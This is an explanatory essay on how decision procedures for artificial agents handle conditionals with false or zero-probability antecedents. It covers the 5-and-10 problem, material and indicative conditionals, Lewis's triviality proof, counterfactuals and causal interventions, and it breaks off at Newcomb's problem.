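# Conditionals with false or probability-zero antecedents in decision procedures for artificial agents

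## Why does a decision procedure reason about actions it will not take?

A decision procedure is a method for picking one action out of several, and decision theory studies what makes such a method good. In most of these methods, the agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) considers what happens if it takes each action, then takes the one with the best result. To consider an action this way, the agent relies on a conditional, a statement with an "if" part (the antecedent) and a "then" part (the consequent).

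The agent will take only one of the actions, so the antecedents about the others are false. People reason from false antecedents every day, and it rarely causes them problems. For an artificial agent to do the same, a programmer has to specify what the conditional means, and several natural definitions fail once the agent knows enough about itself to be certain what it will do.

### A choice between $5 and $10

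Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, state the usual recipe: go through the available actions, calculate the expected utility of each, and select the action with the highest. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants an outcome. Expected utility is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

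EU(a) = Σₒ P(o, if the agent does a) × U(o)

The word "if" in the formula causes difficulty. Soares and Fallenstein point out that maximizing expected utility does not by itself determine which action is best, because the answer also depends on how the agent constructs the situation in which it does a.

A small example shows the difficulty. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) writes the situation as two short programs. The agent is a program A(), which returns either 5 or 10. The universe is a program U(), which returns a payoff of 10 if A() = 10 and 5 if A() = 5. There are no other players and no hidden facts, and the agent should obviously take the $10.

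A deterministic agent always gives the same output for the same input. If it is a good program, it returns 10, so the statement "A() = 5" is false, and was false before the program ran. With a hundred bills on the table, ninety-nine such statements would be false, and the procedure would still need a number for each of them.

Shmi, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Decision Theory* (2018) by Demski and Garrabrant, suggested that the agent could skip the untaken action. The agent would examine its own algorithm, see that it leads to the $10, and stop there. On this view, anyone who took the $5 would be a different agent. Vladimir Nesov replied that the examination is pointless unless the agent uses the result, and that an agent which does use it needs a response ready for every result it might get, including "$5".

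Nesov seems to have the stronger argument. An agent that predicts it will take the $5 and then takes it obeys the rule "find out which bill I am going to take, and take it" just as well as an agent that predicts and takes the $10, because the rule doesn't depend on which bill is worth more. To use the fact that $10 is more than $5, the agent has to compare the two bills, and for that it needs a value for the bill it will not take.

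### Agents outside and inside their world

Mathematicians write the last step of the recipe as "arg max", an operation that takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action with the highest score. Someone must supply this function first. Demski and Garrabrant use a character named Alexei, who plays a video game, to illustrate when it is reasonable to assume the function is available. The game turns button presses into pictures on a screen. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head and work out what any sequence of presses would produce. His brain is not part of the game, so no fact about it can interfere with the calculation.

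Much formal work on ideal agents assumes an agent like Alexei. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that learns to do well in any computable environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" and makes the same comparison to a person playing a video game.

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent, which means she is part of the world she reasons about and can reason about herself. Her action is a fact about that world. She has to infer the function that Alexei starts with, but the facts alone do not determine it. Suppose she works out that A() = 10 and U() = 10. Any function that gives 10 for the $10 fits those facts, whether it gives 5, 0 or a million for the $5. Garrabrant raised the same difficulty in the thread under abramdemski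 and Garrabrant's post, using an agent that chooses a probability of taking the $10. If it proves that its probability is 1/2 and its utility is 7.5, has it proved that its utility would be 7.5 at every probability? Experience does not determine the function either, because "Untaken Actions are not Observable", as Garrabrant wrote in a heading of *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017).

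In this example, an agent can easily get the right answer by reading the line for the $5 in the text of U() and ignoring what it knows about A(). Demski conceded in the thread that an agent that draws a boundary between itself and its environment has already solved the problem. People who look at the puzzle from outside draw this boundary without noticing. They picture a universe with a hole in it and try different agents in the hole. Demski and Garrabrant say that cutting the hole is most of the work of solving the problem.

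People disagree about whether an agent can always rely on such a boundary. Abe Dillon, another commenter on abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, held that an agent's inputs and outputs must be well defined at some point, just as a processor has a definite number of pins. The user dxu replied that nothing in physics marks matter as input or output, and that an agent which models only its official channels cannot represent damage to its own hardware, or a rival who inspects that hardware and predicts what it will do. Dillon's boundary is adequate for a choice between two bills on a table. It is harder to defend when something in the environment, such as a copy of the agent's program, depends on that program other than through the agent's output.

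The distinction matters in current research partly because of copies and near-copies of agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of several learning agents that must predict one another. Its agents predict their own actions along with their observations, so evidence about either can bear on the other. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that also models its actions and observations together. Such agents have beliefs about what they will do, and they must reason about alternatives while holding those beliefs.

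### Four kinds of "if"

The "if" in the recipe can be read in at least four ways. The material conditional of classical logic, A → B, is false only when A is true and B is false. The indicative conditional is the ordinary "if A is so, B is so", which speakers use while they still consider A possible. Speakers can use the counterfactual conditional, "if A were so, B would be so", even when they know that A is false. The Bayesian conditional is the conditional probability P(B|A), normally defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A).

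Decision procedures differ in how they read the "if" in a conditional about an action. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the Bayesian reading, P(o|a), the probability of outcome o given action a, and ranks actions by expected utility conditional on taking them. Meulemans and colleagues explain this as choosing the action that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would bring about. A problem set from MIT OpenCourseWare expresses this with counterfactuals about whether a state of the world would come about if you were to perform the act.

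In the choice between the two bills, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the $10, as long as the agent gives each action nonzero probability. They disagree on the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent and its exact copy each choose to cooperate or defect. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. CDT treats the copy's choice as fixed. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so CDT recommends defection whatever p is. EDT accounts for the fact that the copies will match, so it values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 1, and recommends cooperation.

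Other procedures rely on formal proof. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it line by line. These procedures usually work in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a formal theory of the natural numbers. PA can also describe programs and proofs, because numbers can encode them. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that searches for proofs in PA of material conditionals such as "A() = 10 → U() = 10", starting with the outcomes it ranks highest.

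### How false is the antecedent?

An antecedent can be false in different ways, and the differences matter to the agent. The table illustrates this with the antecedent "the agent takes the $5", for an agent that will choose the $10.

| Grade of antecedent | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False but unknown to the agent | The agent will take the $10 and has not yet found this out | It is still deliberating and gives the $5 a probability of 0.3 |
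| Believed false with probability 1 | The agent is certain that it will not take the $5, with or without a proof | It has always taken the larger bill and treats the pattern as certain |
| Provably false | The theory the agent reasons in, such as PA, proves A() ≠ 5 | It can trace its own source code to the output 10 |
| Logically impossible | Given what the program is, the output 5 would contradict logic or arithmetic | Any deterministic program that returns 10 on this input |

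The grades can overlap because impossibility is a property of the statement, while ignorance and certainty are properties of the agent. An antecedent may be logically impossible without the agent knowing it. Soares and Fallenstein note that a reasoner may have a program's full source code and know all the rules of logic but still be unsure what the program will return, much as someone can know the rules of multiplication but not the product of two long numbers. If a program finishes, PA can prove what it returns by tracing the computation step by step. For such programs, "provably false" and "logically impossible" differ in practice only because a real agent may lack the time to find the proof.

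In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's post, Ian Televan asked why conditionals with false antecedents should be a problem for a formal agent. Demski answered that a material conditional with a false antecedent is always true, and that the Bayesian conditional is undefined when the antecedent has probability zero. A commenter called TAG objected that a formal system can detect a contradiction but cannot react to a statement that is false only for reasons outside the system. Demski agreed and clarified that he meant "demonstrably false antecedents".

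The correction is right for an agent that searches for proofs. As long as the agent cannot refute "A() = 5", it can suppose that statement is true, read the program U(), and conclude that it would get $5. An agent that works with probabilities can fail even without a refutation. If it is certain that it will not take an action, it gives that action probability zero, and conditioning on the action then means dividing by zero.

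An agent can also go wrong before it has drawn any conclusion about which action it will take. In the LessWrong wiki entry *5 and 10*, an agent reasons that it is a money-optimizer, so if it chooses the $5, then $5 must be more money than $10, and therefore it should choose the $5. The agent believes that it maximizes money and that ten is more than five, which together rule out taking the $5. When it supposes that it takes the $5 anyway, it has to drop one of these beliefs, and it drops the belief that ten is more than five.

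Standard probability theory puts an agent straight into the later grades because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that every logical truth gets probability 1. Suppose such an agent knows its own source code and its input. If the code is deterministic and returns 10 on this input, that fact is a mathematical truth, so the agent gives it probability 1. Since the agent also knows that it is running this program, it is certain that it will take the $10, and it gives taking the $5 probability zero before it has compared the two. If the program instead returns 5, the agent is certain that it will take the $5, and the action with probability zero is the better one.

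Demski and Garrabrant observe that a logically omniscient agent cannot avoid this problem, and that realistic agents, which are not omniscient, may run into it too. The problem arises once an agent can work out which action it will take, and for a short program that may not require much reasoning power.

### Why study such an easy choice?

Konstantin Surkov pointed out, in a comment that Rob Bensinger copied into the thread under abramdemski and Garrabrant's post, that a human reasons about his own actions and takes the $10 without difficulty. Demski replied that a person who knows she will take the $10 may well have absurd beliefs about the alternative, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5. These beliefs do no harm because she is taking the right bill. A formal agent can instead be taking the $5, know this, and hold equally absurd beliefs about the $10 that stop it from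 seeing its mistake. A valid proof about its own behaviour is one way an agent can end up in this situation.

The example interests Demski and Garrabrant because it remains unclear what an action's consequences are even when the agent knows everything about the world and only has to choose the larger pile of money. They write that they are not worried that intelligent machines will one day run into trouble by inferring their own actions. They think that a theory of choice that cannot explain this case has some of its basic concepts wrong, and that future developers of powerful systems would be badly placed if they still relied on those concepts. Soares and Fallenstein similarly want a formal definition of a good decision that engineers could use to judge practical methods, and that no computer would ever need to run.

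Dillon was unpersuaded and thought the example of the two bills showed only the familiar brittleness of logic-based systems, which engineers have largely given up in favour of statistical ones. That is a fair reason to doubt that a deployed machine will ever pass up $10 because of a theorem, but it does not resolve the theoretical problem, which the Bayesian conditional has too. According to Demski, somebody had once seriously proposed an agent much like the faulty design, and a programmer unaware of the flaw might write one by accident.

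When Televan examined his own thinking, he found that he could imagine taking the worse action only by being "selectively blind" to the fact that he never would. Demski accepted this description and wrote that the problem is to formalize the blindness so that an agent reliably gets good results from it.

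## What do material and indicative conditionals say when the antecedent is false?

Logicians define the material conditional with a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsity for its two parts. In the table below, A stands for "I take the $10" and B for "I get $10".

| A | B | A → B | A → not-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true |
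| false | true | true | true |
| false | false | true | true |

An agent that takes the $5 is in the bottom row. For this agent, "if I take the $10, I get $10" is true. "If I take the $10, I get $0" is also true, because the consequent makes no difference once the antecedent is false.

The two conditionals are consistent, and together they imply only that the agent does not take the $10. This kind of inference can be useful. Dorothy Edgington's *Indicative Conditionals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) retells Timothy Williamson's example of a nuclear plant with a detector that controls several warning lights. If the detector works, every light is red when the core is overheating and green when it is not. If the detector is broken, each light is red or green at random. One engineer sees a red light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is overheating. Another sees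 a green light and reports that if the detector is working, the core is not overheating. A controller who trusts both engineers and reads their reports as material conditionals can correctly conclude that the detector is broken.

Edgington also gives the main argument for the material reading. Suppose all you know about two balls in a bag is that at least one is red. That seems enough to know that if the first ball isn't red, the second one is. You would need more information to know this if the indicative conditional were stronger than the material conditional.

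### False antecedents and explosion

An agent that knows it will take the $5 can derive "if I take the $10, I get $0" in two steps. It does not take the $10, so either it does not take the $10 or it gets $0. That "either-or" statement is equivalent to the material conditional. This inference, which reflects the bottom half of the table, is easy to confuse with explosion, the rule of classical logic that a contradiction implies every statement. Explosion needs both a statement and its negation as premises. The agent has only the negation, "I do not take the $10", and its beliefs are consistent.

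*The Logic of Conditionals* (Adams, 1965) gives a proof of this form. The premise is that John will be on the 10 o'clock plane, and the conclusion is that if he is not on it, he will be on the one at 11. Adams expected most readers to distrust the proof even if they could not explain what was wrong with it.

If an agent supposes A while keeping not-A among its premises, every statement follows within that supposition by explosion, including "I get $0". A rule called conditional proof then lets the agent leave the supposition and assert "if A, I get $0". Blocking explosion would not stop the agent from deriving this conditional, because a paraconsistent logic, which has no rule of explosion, normally still allows the two-step derivation.

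The conditional is also harmless on its own. To conclude that it gets $0, the agent would need A as well, and A is false. The harm occurs when a decision procedure uses the conditional to predict the value of taking the $10.

### How probable is a material conditional?

The same problem affects agents that are unsure what they will do. A → B is false only when A is true and B is false, so

P(A → B) = 1 − P(A and not-B) = 1 − P(A)P(not-B|A).

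The conditional probability P(B|A) equals 1 − P(not-B|A). Subtracting it gives

P(A → B) − P(B|A) = P(not-A)P(not-B|A).

The probability of the material conditional is never lower than P(B|A). When P(A) is positive, the two are equal only if A is certain or B is certain given A. Suppose P(A) = 0.01 and P(B|A) = 0.1. Then P(A and not-B) is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the material conditional has a probability of 0.991. Almost all of that comes from the 0.99 probability that A is false.

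An agent that ranked its actions by the probabilities of material conditionals would choose badly. Suppose it can take either a $10 bill, which is genuine with probability 0.95, or a sealed envelope, which contains $10 with probability 0.1 and is otherwise empty. The agent expects to take the bill with probability 0.99 and the envelope with probability 0.01. The material conditional "if I take the envelope, I get $10" has probability 1 − 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.991, while "if I take the bill, I get $10" has probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.9505. The agent therefore takes the envelope, even though taking the bill is more than nine times as likely to yield $10.

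The agent can also get the original choice between $5 and $10 wrong if it puts these probabilities into the expected-utility formula. Suppose it is 99% sure that it will take the $10. "If I take the $5, I get $5" has probability 1, and "if I take the $5, I get $10" has probability 0.99 because its antecedent is probably false. Taking the $5 scores 5 × 1 + 10 × 0.99 = 14.9, and taking the $10 scores 10 × 1 + 5 × 0.01 = 10.05, so the agent takes the $5. If it is instead 99% sure that it will take the $5, the scores are 5.1 for the $5 and 14.95 for the $10, so it takes the $10. The less the agent expects to take an action, the higher that action scores. The two scores are equal when the agent's probability of taking the $10 is two-thirds, and above that it prefers the $5.

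Edgington gives an everyday example of the same effect. Travellers think there is a 0.2 chance that a road will be impassable if it snows. When the chance of snow is 0.5, the material conditional "if it snows, the road will be impassable" has probability 0.6. If the chance of snow drops to 0.25, the probability of the material conditional rises to 0.8, although nobody has learned anything about the road. The conditional probability stays at 0.2 throughout. An agent needs this stability when it evaluates an action, because the value of a $10 bill does not depend on how likely the agent is to pick it up.

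These faults rarely show up in mathematics, where the material conditional is standard. Adams suggested that this is because mathematicians require certainty before they assert something. If an agent is certain of A → B and still gives A some positive probability, then P(B|A) is also 1. A procedure that relies on proofs can therefore safely use material conditionals about actions it still considers possible, but this guarantee no longer holds once it is certain that A is false.

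### The Ramsey test and Adams's thesis

People usually judge an indicative conditional by supposing that the antecedent is true and asking how likely the consequent would then be, not by how likely the antecedent is to be false. Philosophers now call this the Ramsey test, after a 1929 note by Frank Ramsey, which Edgington quotes. Ramsey wrote that two people who argue about "If p, will q?" and are both in doubt about p are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis. He described this as fixing their degrees of belief in q given p.

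Ernest Adams developed the idea into Adams's thesis, the claim that the acceptability of "if A, B" is the conditional probability P(B|A). He reached it in his 1965 paper by considering bets. People treat a bet on "if A, B" as conditional on A, so the bettor wins if A and B are both true, loses if A is true and B is false, and gets the stake back if A is false. Adams proposed that it is reasonable to assert an uncertain conditional when the bet is much more likely to win than to lose.

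It isn't enough for the bet to be unlikely to lose. Adams's example was a bet that Chinese astronauts will grow rice on the moon if they are the first to land there, which would probably not lose only because it would probably be called off. Likewise, a bet on "if I take the envelope, I get $10" wins with probability 0.001, loses with probability 0.009 and is called off with probability 0.99. The probability that it does not lose is 0.991, which is the probability of the material conditional. But the bet is nine times as likely to lose as to win, so P(B|A) is only 0.1.

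Adams also changed the test for validity. In an ordinary valid argument, the improbability of the conclusion (1 minus its probability) cannot exceed the total improbability of the premises. Adams required the same of arguments that contain indicative conditionals, using P(B|A) as the conditional's probability. The agent's argument "I will not take the envelope, so if I take it, I get $10" is no longer valid under this test, because the premise has an improbability of 0.01 and the conclusion has an improbability of 0.9.

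### Can the material reading be defended?

The philosopher H. P. Grice accepted the material truth table and attributed the odd results to the rules of conversation. Speakers mislead their listeners when they say something weaker than they know. Someone who knows that John is in the pub, and that he never goes near libraries, can truthfully say "if he's not in the pub, he's in the library", but this would be an unhelpful answer to someone asking where John is.

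Edgington agrees that speakers mislead people this way, but replies that the difficulty already exists in what people believe. Without saying anything, someone can think the Republicans will lose an election and reject the claim that they will double income tax if they win. Grice's defence is even less useful for an artificial agent. The agent isn't talking to anyone when it ranks its actions, so no rule of conversation would stop it from using the figure of 0.991.

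Frank Jackson also kept the truth table, but he added a special rule about when to assert a conditional. On his account, someone who says "if A, B" signals that their belief in A → B is robust, which at first meant that they would keep the belief if they learned A. A belief that rests only on the falsity of A is not robust. For example, if the agent learned that it was taking the $10, it would give up its belief that it gets $0 if it takes the $10, rather than expect to get nothing.

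Jackson measured robustness by the probability of A → B given A, which equals P(B|A). A decision procedure that used only robust conditionals would in effect rank actions by conditional probability, and the material truth table would no longer affect the ranking. Jackson's theory therefore explains how a conditional can be true but unfit to act on, but it doesn't give an agent a new way to compare actions.

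### Lewis's triviality proof

Adams's thesis specifies how confident people should be in "if A, B", but it does not require the conditional to be a statement that is true or false. If it were, an agent could store the conditional among its beliefs, combine it with others using "and" and "or", and give it a probability in the ordinary way.

Stalnaker (1970), in *Probability and Conditionals*, hoped that probability theory would clarify the logic of conditionals. He had already proposed that "if A, B" is true when B is true in the possible world that makes A true and otherwise differs least from the actual world. He conjectured that the probability of "if A, B" always equals P(B|A) when P(A) is positive.

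Lewis (1976) proved in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities* that no statement can have this property for every reasonable set of beliefs. If A ⇒ B is the supposed statement, Lewis assumes that P(A ⇒ B) = P(B|A) for every reasonable probability function P. He also assumes that a reasonable person who learns E can replace P with the probabilities conditional on E and still be reasonable. Finally, he assumes that "A and B" and "A and not-B" both have positive probability. The proof then takes four steps.

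1. Split the probability of A ⇒ B into two cases: P(A ⇒ B) = P(A ⇒ B|B)P(B) + P(A ⇒ B|not-B)P(not-B).
2. Suppose the person learns B. The thesis still holds for the new probabilities, so P(A ⇒ B|B) = P(B|A and B) = 1.
3. Suppose instead that the person learns not-B. By the same reasoning, P(A ⇒ B|not-B) = P(B|A and not-B) = 0.
4. Put these values into the first line: P(A ⇒ B) = 1 × P(B) + 0 × P(not-B) = P(B). Since P(A ⇒ B) was supposed to equal P(B|A), it follows that P(B|A) = P(B).

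This result is absurd because it means A never has any bearing on B. In Lewis's example of a fair die, the probability of a six is 1/6, but it is 1/3 given that the number is even. Suppose again that the $10 bill is genuine with probability 0.95, and that the agent is equally likely to take the $10 or the $5. The agent's probability of getting $10 is 0.475 overall and 0.95 if it takes the $10. If these two probabilities had to be equal, taking the $10 would be no evidence of getting $10. Lewis called the result "triviality" because the thesis can hold only in a language too weak to describe three mutually exclusive possibilities.

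In *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities II*, Lewis (1986) answered two of several objections to the assumption about learning. One is that B and not-B may not both be possible as a person's total evidence. Lewis reran the proof for a finite set of possible bodies of evidence, exactly one of which is true, and got the same result. The other objection is that sensible people never become completely certain of their evidence. Richard Jeffrey had proposed a rule for such people, which raises the probability of the evidence to some value below 1 without changing the probabilities conditional on the evidence. Lewis proved a triviality result for that rule as well.

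Lewis conceded that his proofs do not affect theories in which "if A, B" expresses a different proposition for each set of beliefs. But Stalnaker later proved that, at least for his own conditional, his equation cannot hold for all propositions even within a single set of beliefs. Edgington adds that when people learn something relevant, they seem to change their minds about the same conditional rather than start thinking about a new one.

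Another reply gives conditionals a third truth value. In Bruno de Finetti's 1936 theory, "if A, B" is true if A and B are both true, false if A is true and B is false, and undefined if A is false. Its "probability" is the chance that it is true given that it is either true or false, which equals P(B|A). Schwarz explains in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals* that these "probabilities" do not obey the standard laws of probability, so the proof fails at its first step.

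The third value causes a problem when someone joins two conditionals with "and". An agent choosing between the bills needs to consider something like "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $10". One of the antecedents is always false, so one half of the sentence is always undefined. De Finetti counts an "and" sentence as true only if both halves are true, so this one can never be true. Schwarz considers a different rule, which counts an "and" sentence as true if one half is true and the other is undefined. But that rule has the strange effect that joining "if A, B" to any logical truth turns it into a material conditional.

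In *How to model the probabilities of conditionals*, Fitelson (2019) argues, against Lewis and others, that the proof gives no reason to abandon Adams's thesis, because it relies on too strong an idea of what makes a constraint on beliefs a requirement of rationality. He adds that Lewis later gave up this idea in other contexts. Edgington also keeps the thesis, but she takes Lewis's result as evidence that a conditional is not an ordinary proposition. In her view, it involves one proposition that a person supposes and another that they judge under that supposition.

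The dispute has little effect on EDT, which uses only P(o|a) and never has to treat "if a, o" as a statement. It matters more for a designer who wants the agent to believe or prove conditionals, because no ordinary proposition with a fixed meaning always has probability P(o|a).

### What if the antecedent has probability zero?

Ramsey was writing about people who are unsure whether p is true. Adams's thesis uses a ratio that is undefined when P(A) is zero, and Stalnaker and Lewis limited their equation to cases where P(A) is positive. An agent that has traced its own code to the output 10 is no longer unsure whether it will take the $5, so none of these accounts covers its conditional "if I take the $5, I get $5".

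Adams filled the gap with a convention that gives an indicative conditional the value 1 when its antecedent is certain to be false. His account of betting helps to explain this choice. He called the assertion of a conditional "strictly justified" when a bet on it is certain not to lose. If A is certain to be false, a bet on "if A, B" will be called off, so it can't lose. The same holds for a bet on "if A, not-B", so both conditionals get the value 1. The indicative then agrees with the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false.

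This is a reasonable convention for a logician who wants every conditional to have a value, but an agent should not act on it. The conditional about the envelope has the value 0.1 when P(A) is 0.01 or one in a billion, but 1 when P(A) is zero. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take the $10 and puts Adams's values into the expected-utility formula. The $10 scores 10. The $5 scores 5 × 1 + 10 × 1 = 15, because "I get $5" and "I get $10" both have the value 1 on the supposition that it takes the $5. The agent would therefore take the $5, even though it was certain that it would take the $10. If it had been even slightly less certain, the $5 would have scored 5 and the agent would have taken the $10.

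Jonathan Bennett held that nobody has any use for an indicative conditional whose antecedent they are certain is false. Edgington similarly says that if you know for sure that Ann is in Paris, you don't entertain thoughts that begin "If Ann is not in Paris". She notes that defenders of the material conditional can argue that if people never assess such conditionals, their intuitions can't show that the truth table is wrong about them.

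Bennett's view fits human deliberation fairly well, because a person usually considers both bills while the choice is still open and becomes certain only by choosing. An agent that learns its action from its source code may become certain before it has compared the bills. On Bennett's view it then has no indicative conditional about the other bill, so the expected-utility formula is missing a value. This is safer than Adams's convention, which can make the $5 look like the better bill. But an agent that is certain it will take the $5 still can't find out that the $10 is better.

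Edgington mentions two things that people do in this position. They can temporarily pretend that the antecedent is still possible, for example to go along with a listener who doesn't know that it is false. This resembles the selective blindness Televan noticed in his own thinking, and it leaves open which beliefs the agent should ignore while it pretends. They can also switch to the counterfactual and think about what would have happened "if Ann had not been in Paris", while staying certain that she is there.

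## How do counterfactual conditionals handle a false antecedent?

"If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody killed Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is false as far as anyone knows, because Oswald seems to have acted alone. This pair, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), shows that an indicative and a counterfactual conditional can differ in truth. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Counterfactuals*, Lewis credited the pair to Ernest Adams, but Adams's 1970 example was slightly different. Adams thought "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" was justified and "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, Kennedy is alive today" was not. He was careful not to infer that one was true and the other false.

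When people judge the indicative, they keep what they know about the shooting, including that Kennedy died, and conclude that someone else killed him. They are willing to give up the belief that he died when they judge the counterfactual. In the same way, an agent that knows it will take the $10 can give up that belief while it considers taking the $5.

The agent still has to decide which of its other beliefs to keep. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised this problem in 1947 with the sentence "If I had struck this match, it would have lit". Someone who accepts this sentence assumes that the match was dry and that there was oxygen in the room, but can't keep every other fact, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match, but he could not define "cotenable" without using more counterfactuals. In the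 choice between the bills, the agent should keep its belief that the smaller bill is worth $5 and give up its belief that it will end up with $10.

### Nearest possible worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis answered Goodman by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. In Stalnaker's theory, A > B ("if A were so, B would be so") is true if B is true in the single nearest world where A is true. A selection function picks that world. *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference* (Więckowski, 2025) describes it as a function of the antecedent and the actual world.

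Lewis allowed ties, and he ordered worlds by how similar they are to the actual one. On his definition, A > B is true if either of these conditions holds:

- There is no accessible world where A is true. ("Accessible" means possible in whatever sense is relevant.)
- Some accessible world where A and B are both true is closer than any accessible world where A is true and B is false.

If there are always one or more closest worlds where A is true, the second condition just requires B to be true at all of them.

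For an agent that takes the $5, the counterfactuals "if I took the $10, I would get $10" and "if I took the $10, I would get $0" can't both be true as long as taking the $10 is possible, because the agent can't get both amounts in the same nearest world. The corresponding material conditionals are both true.

Counterfactuals also follow different rules of inference. In classical logic, A → C implies (A and B) → C, so a true material conditional stays true when someone adds a condition to its antecedent. Adding a condition to a true counterfactual can make it false. Goodman's match would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. The nearest worlds where I strike the match have oxygen, and the worlds where I strike it without oxygen are further from the actual world. Similarly, an agent can accept that it would get $10 if it took the larger bill, but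 deny that it would get $10 if it took the larger bill and the bill were counterfeit.

The theory depends heavily on what counts as similar. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true, although a world where a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than one with a nuclear war. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking what matters for similarity. Avoiding large and widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by maximizing the region that exactly matches actual history, and then avoiding even small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. On this ranking, the short circuit requires an extra violation and achieves only an approximate resemblance to our peaceful future.

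The ranking does not fit every case. Suppose you decline a bet on heads, and the coin then comes up heads. It seems true that you would have won if you had bet, so people keep the result fixed even though it came after the choice. Lewis admitted he did not know what to make of such examples.

### Backtracking

People can also reason backwards from a supposed action to what must have led to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Frank Jackson's example of a thrill-seeking friend who sits on the edge of a high roof and then steps safely away. If the friend had jumped, they would have fallen to their death. But the friend isn't suicidal, so it also seems right that if they had jumped, they would have put a net below first. Philosophers call the second counterfactual "backtracking" because it supposes a different past to explain the antecedent.

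An agent that backtracks can easily misjudge the $5. It may reason that it always takes the more valuable bill, so if it had taken the $5, the $10 would have been fake and the $5 would have been the right choice. The money-optimizer in the *5 and 10* wiki entry makes a similar mistake when it gives up the belief that ten is more than five. On the forward reading, the $10 stays genuine, and an agent that takes the $5 ends up $5 poorer than it could have been.

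Lewis's ranking normally rules out backtracking because it keeps history the same until about the time of the action. It is less clear that this fits ordinary English. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man known to insist on eight hours of sleep, who went to bed at midnight and got up at 8am. He could naturally say that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. The paper still allows decision theorists to stipulate a conditional that doesn't backtrack. This seems right for artificial agents too, since a programmer can choose what the agent's conditionals mean and doesn't have to match English.

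### Interventions in a causal model

Judea Pearl and others developed a more mechanical way to evaluate counterfactuals, which replaces judgements of similarity with equations. A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, an equation for each variable that depends on others, and an assignment of values that satisfies the equations. The equations have a direction. If a switch controls a light, the switch appears in the equation for the light, but not the other way round.

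The agent evaluates "if A were so, B would be so" by performing an intervention. It replaces the equation for the variable in A with the supposed value, keeps all the other equations, and recomputes everything that depends on that variable. The counterfactual is true if B is true in the result. Replacing one equation plays much the same role as the small violation of law in Lewis's theory.

The choice between the bills needs four variables. C is the agent's program, A is its action, G is whether the $10 bill is genuine, and U is the payoff. There are two equations:

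- A := the output of C
- U := 5 if A = 5; 10 if A = 10 and the bill is genuine; 0 if A = 10 and the bill is fake

Suppose the program returns 10 and the bill is genuine. To find out what would happen if the agent took the $5, we replace the first equation with A := 5. C and G keep their values because neither depends on A, so the second equation gives U = 5. If the agent instead thinks the bill is genuine with probability 0.95, the same method gives an expected payoff of 5 for taking the $5 and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 for taking the $10.

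This calculation does not use the probability that the agent will take the $5, so the answer is 5 even if that probability is zero. The conditional probability P(U = 5|A = 5), by contrast, is undefined when P(A = 5) is zero. The method also helps an agent that has wrongly become certain that it will take the $5. That agent can replace the first equation with A := 10, get 9.5, and see that the $10 is better.

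This assumes that the agent already has the equations. If it has to learn them from records and has always taken the $10, the records contain no cases of taking the $5. The frequency with which the $5 paid $5 is then undefined, so the records alone can't supply the equation. The agent could, for example, generalize from other bills or sometimes take the $5 at random.

Critics ask whether anyone can explain what a structural equation means without using counterfactuals. An explanation that used them would bring back Goodman's circle. This is a serious objection to interventions as an analysis of what "would" means. It matters less to a programmer who already knows how the payoff depends on the action and only wants the agent to use that knowledge.

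### Gibbard and Harper's expected utility

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, put counterfactuals into the expected-utility formula. For each act, the agent considers propositions of the form "if I were to do a, then o would happen" and uses its degree of belief in them:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(a > o) × U(o)

This is the best-known form of CDT. The agent is certain that it would get $5 if it took the $5. If it has no doubts about the larger bill, it is also certain that it would get $10 if it took the $10. The scores are then 5 and 10, even if the agent is certain which bill it will take.

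P(a > o) can differ from P(o|a) because an action can be evidence for something it does not cause. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives the example of a Rolex. If I learn that I own one, I have evidence that I am rich, but buying one makes me poorer.

In Newcomb's problem, this difference leads to a disagreement about what to do. In Kment's version, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, you can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. Yesterday a reliable oracle predicted your choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if she predicted you would take it alone, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. You are 99% confident that she was right, whichever choice you make.

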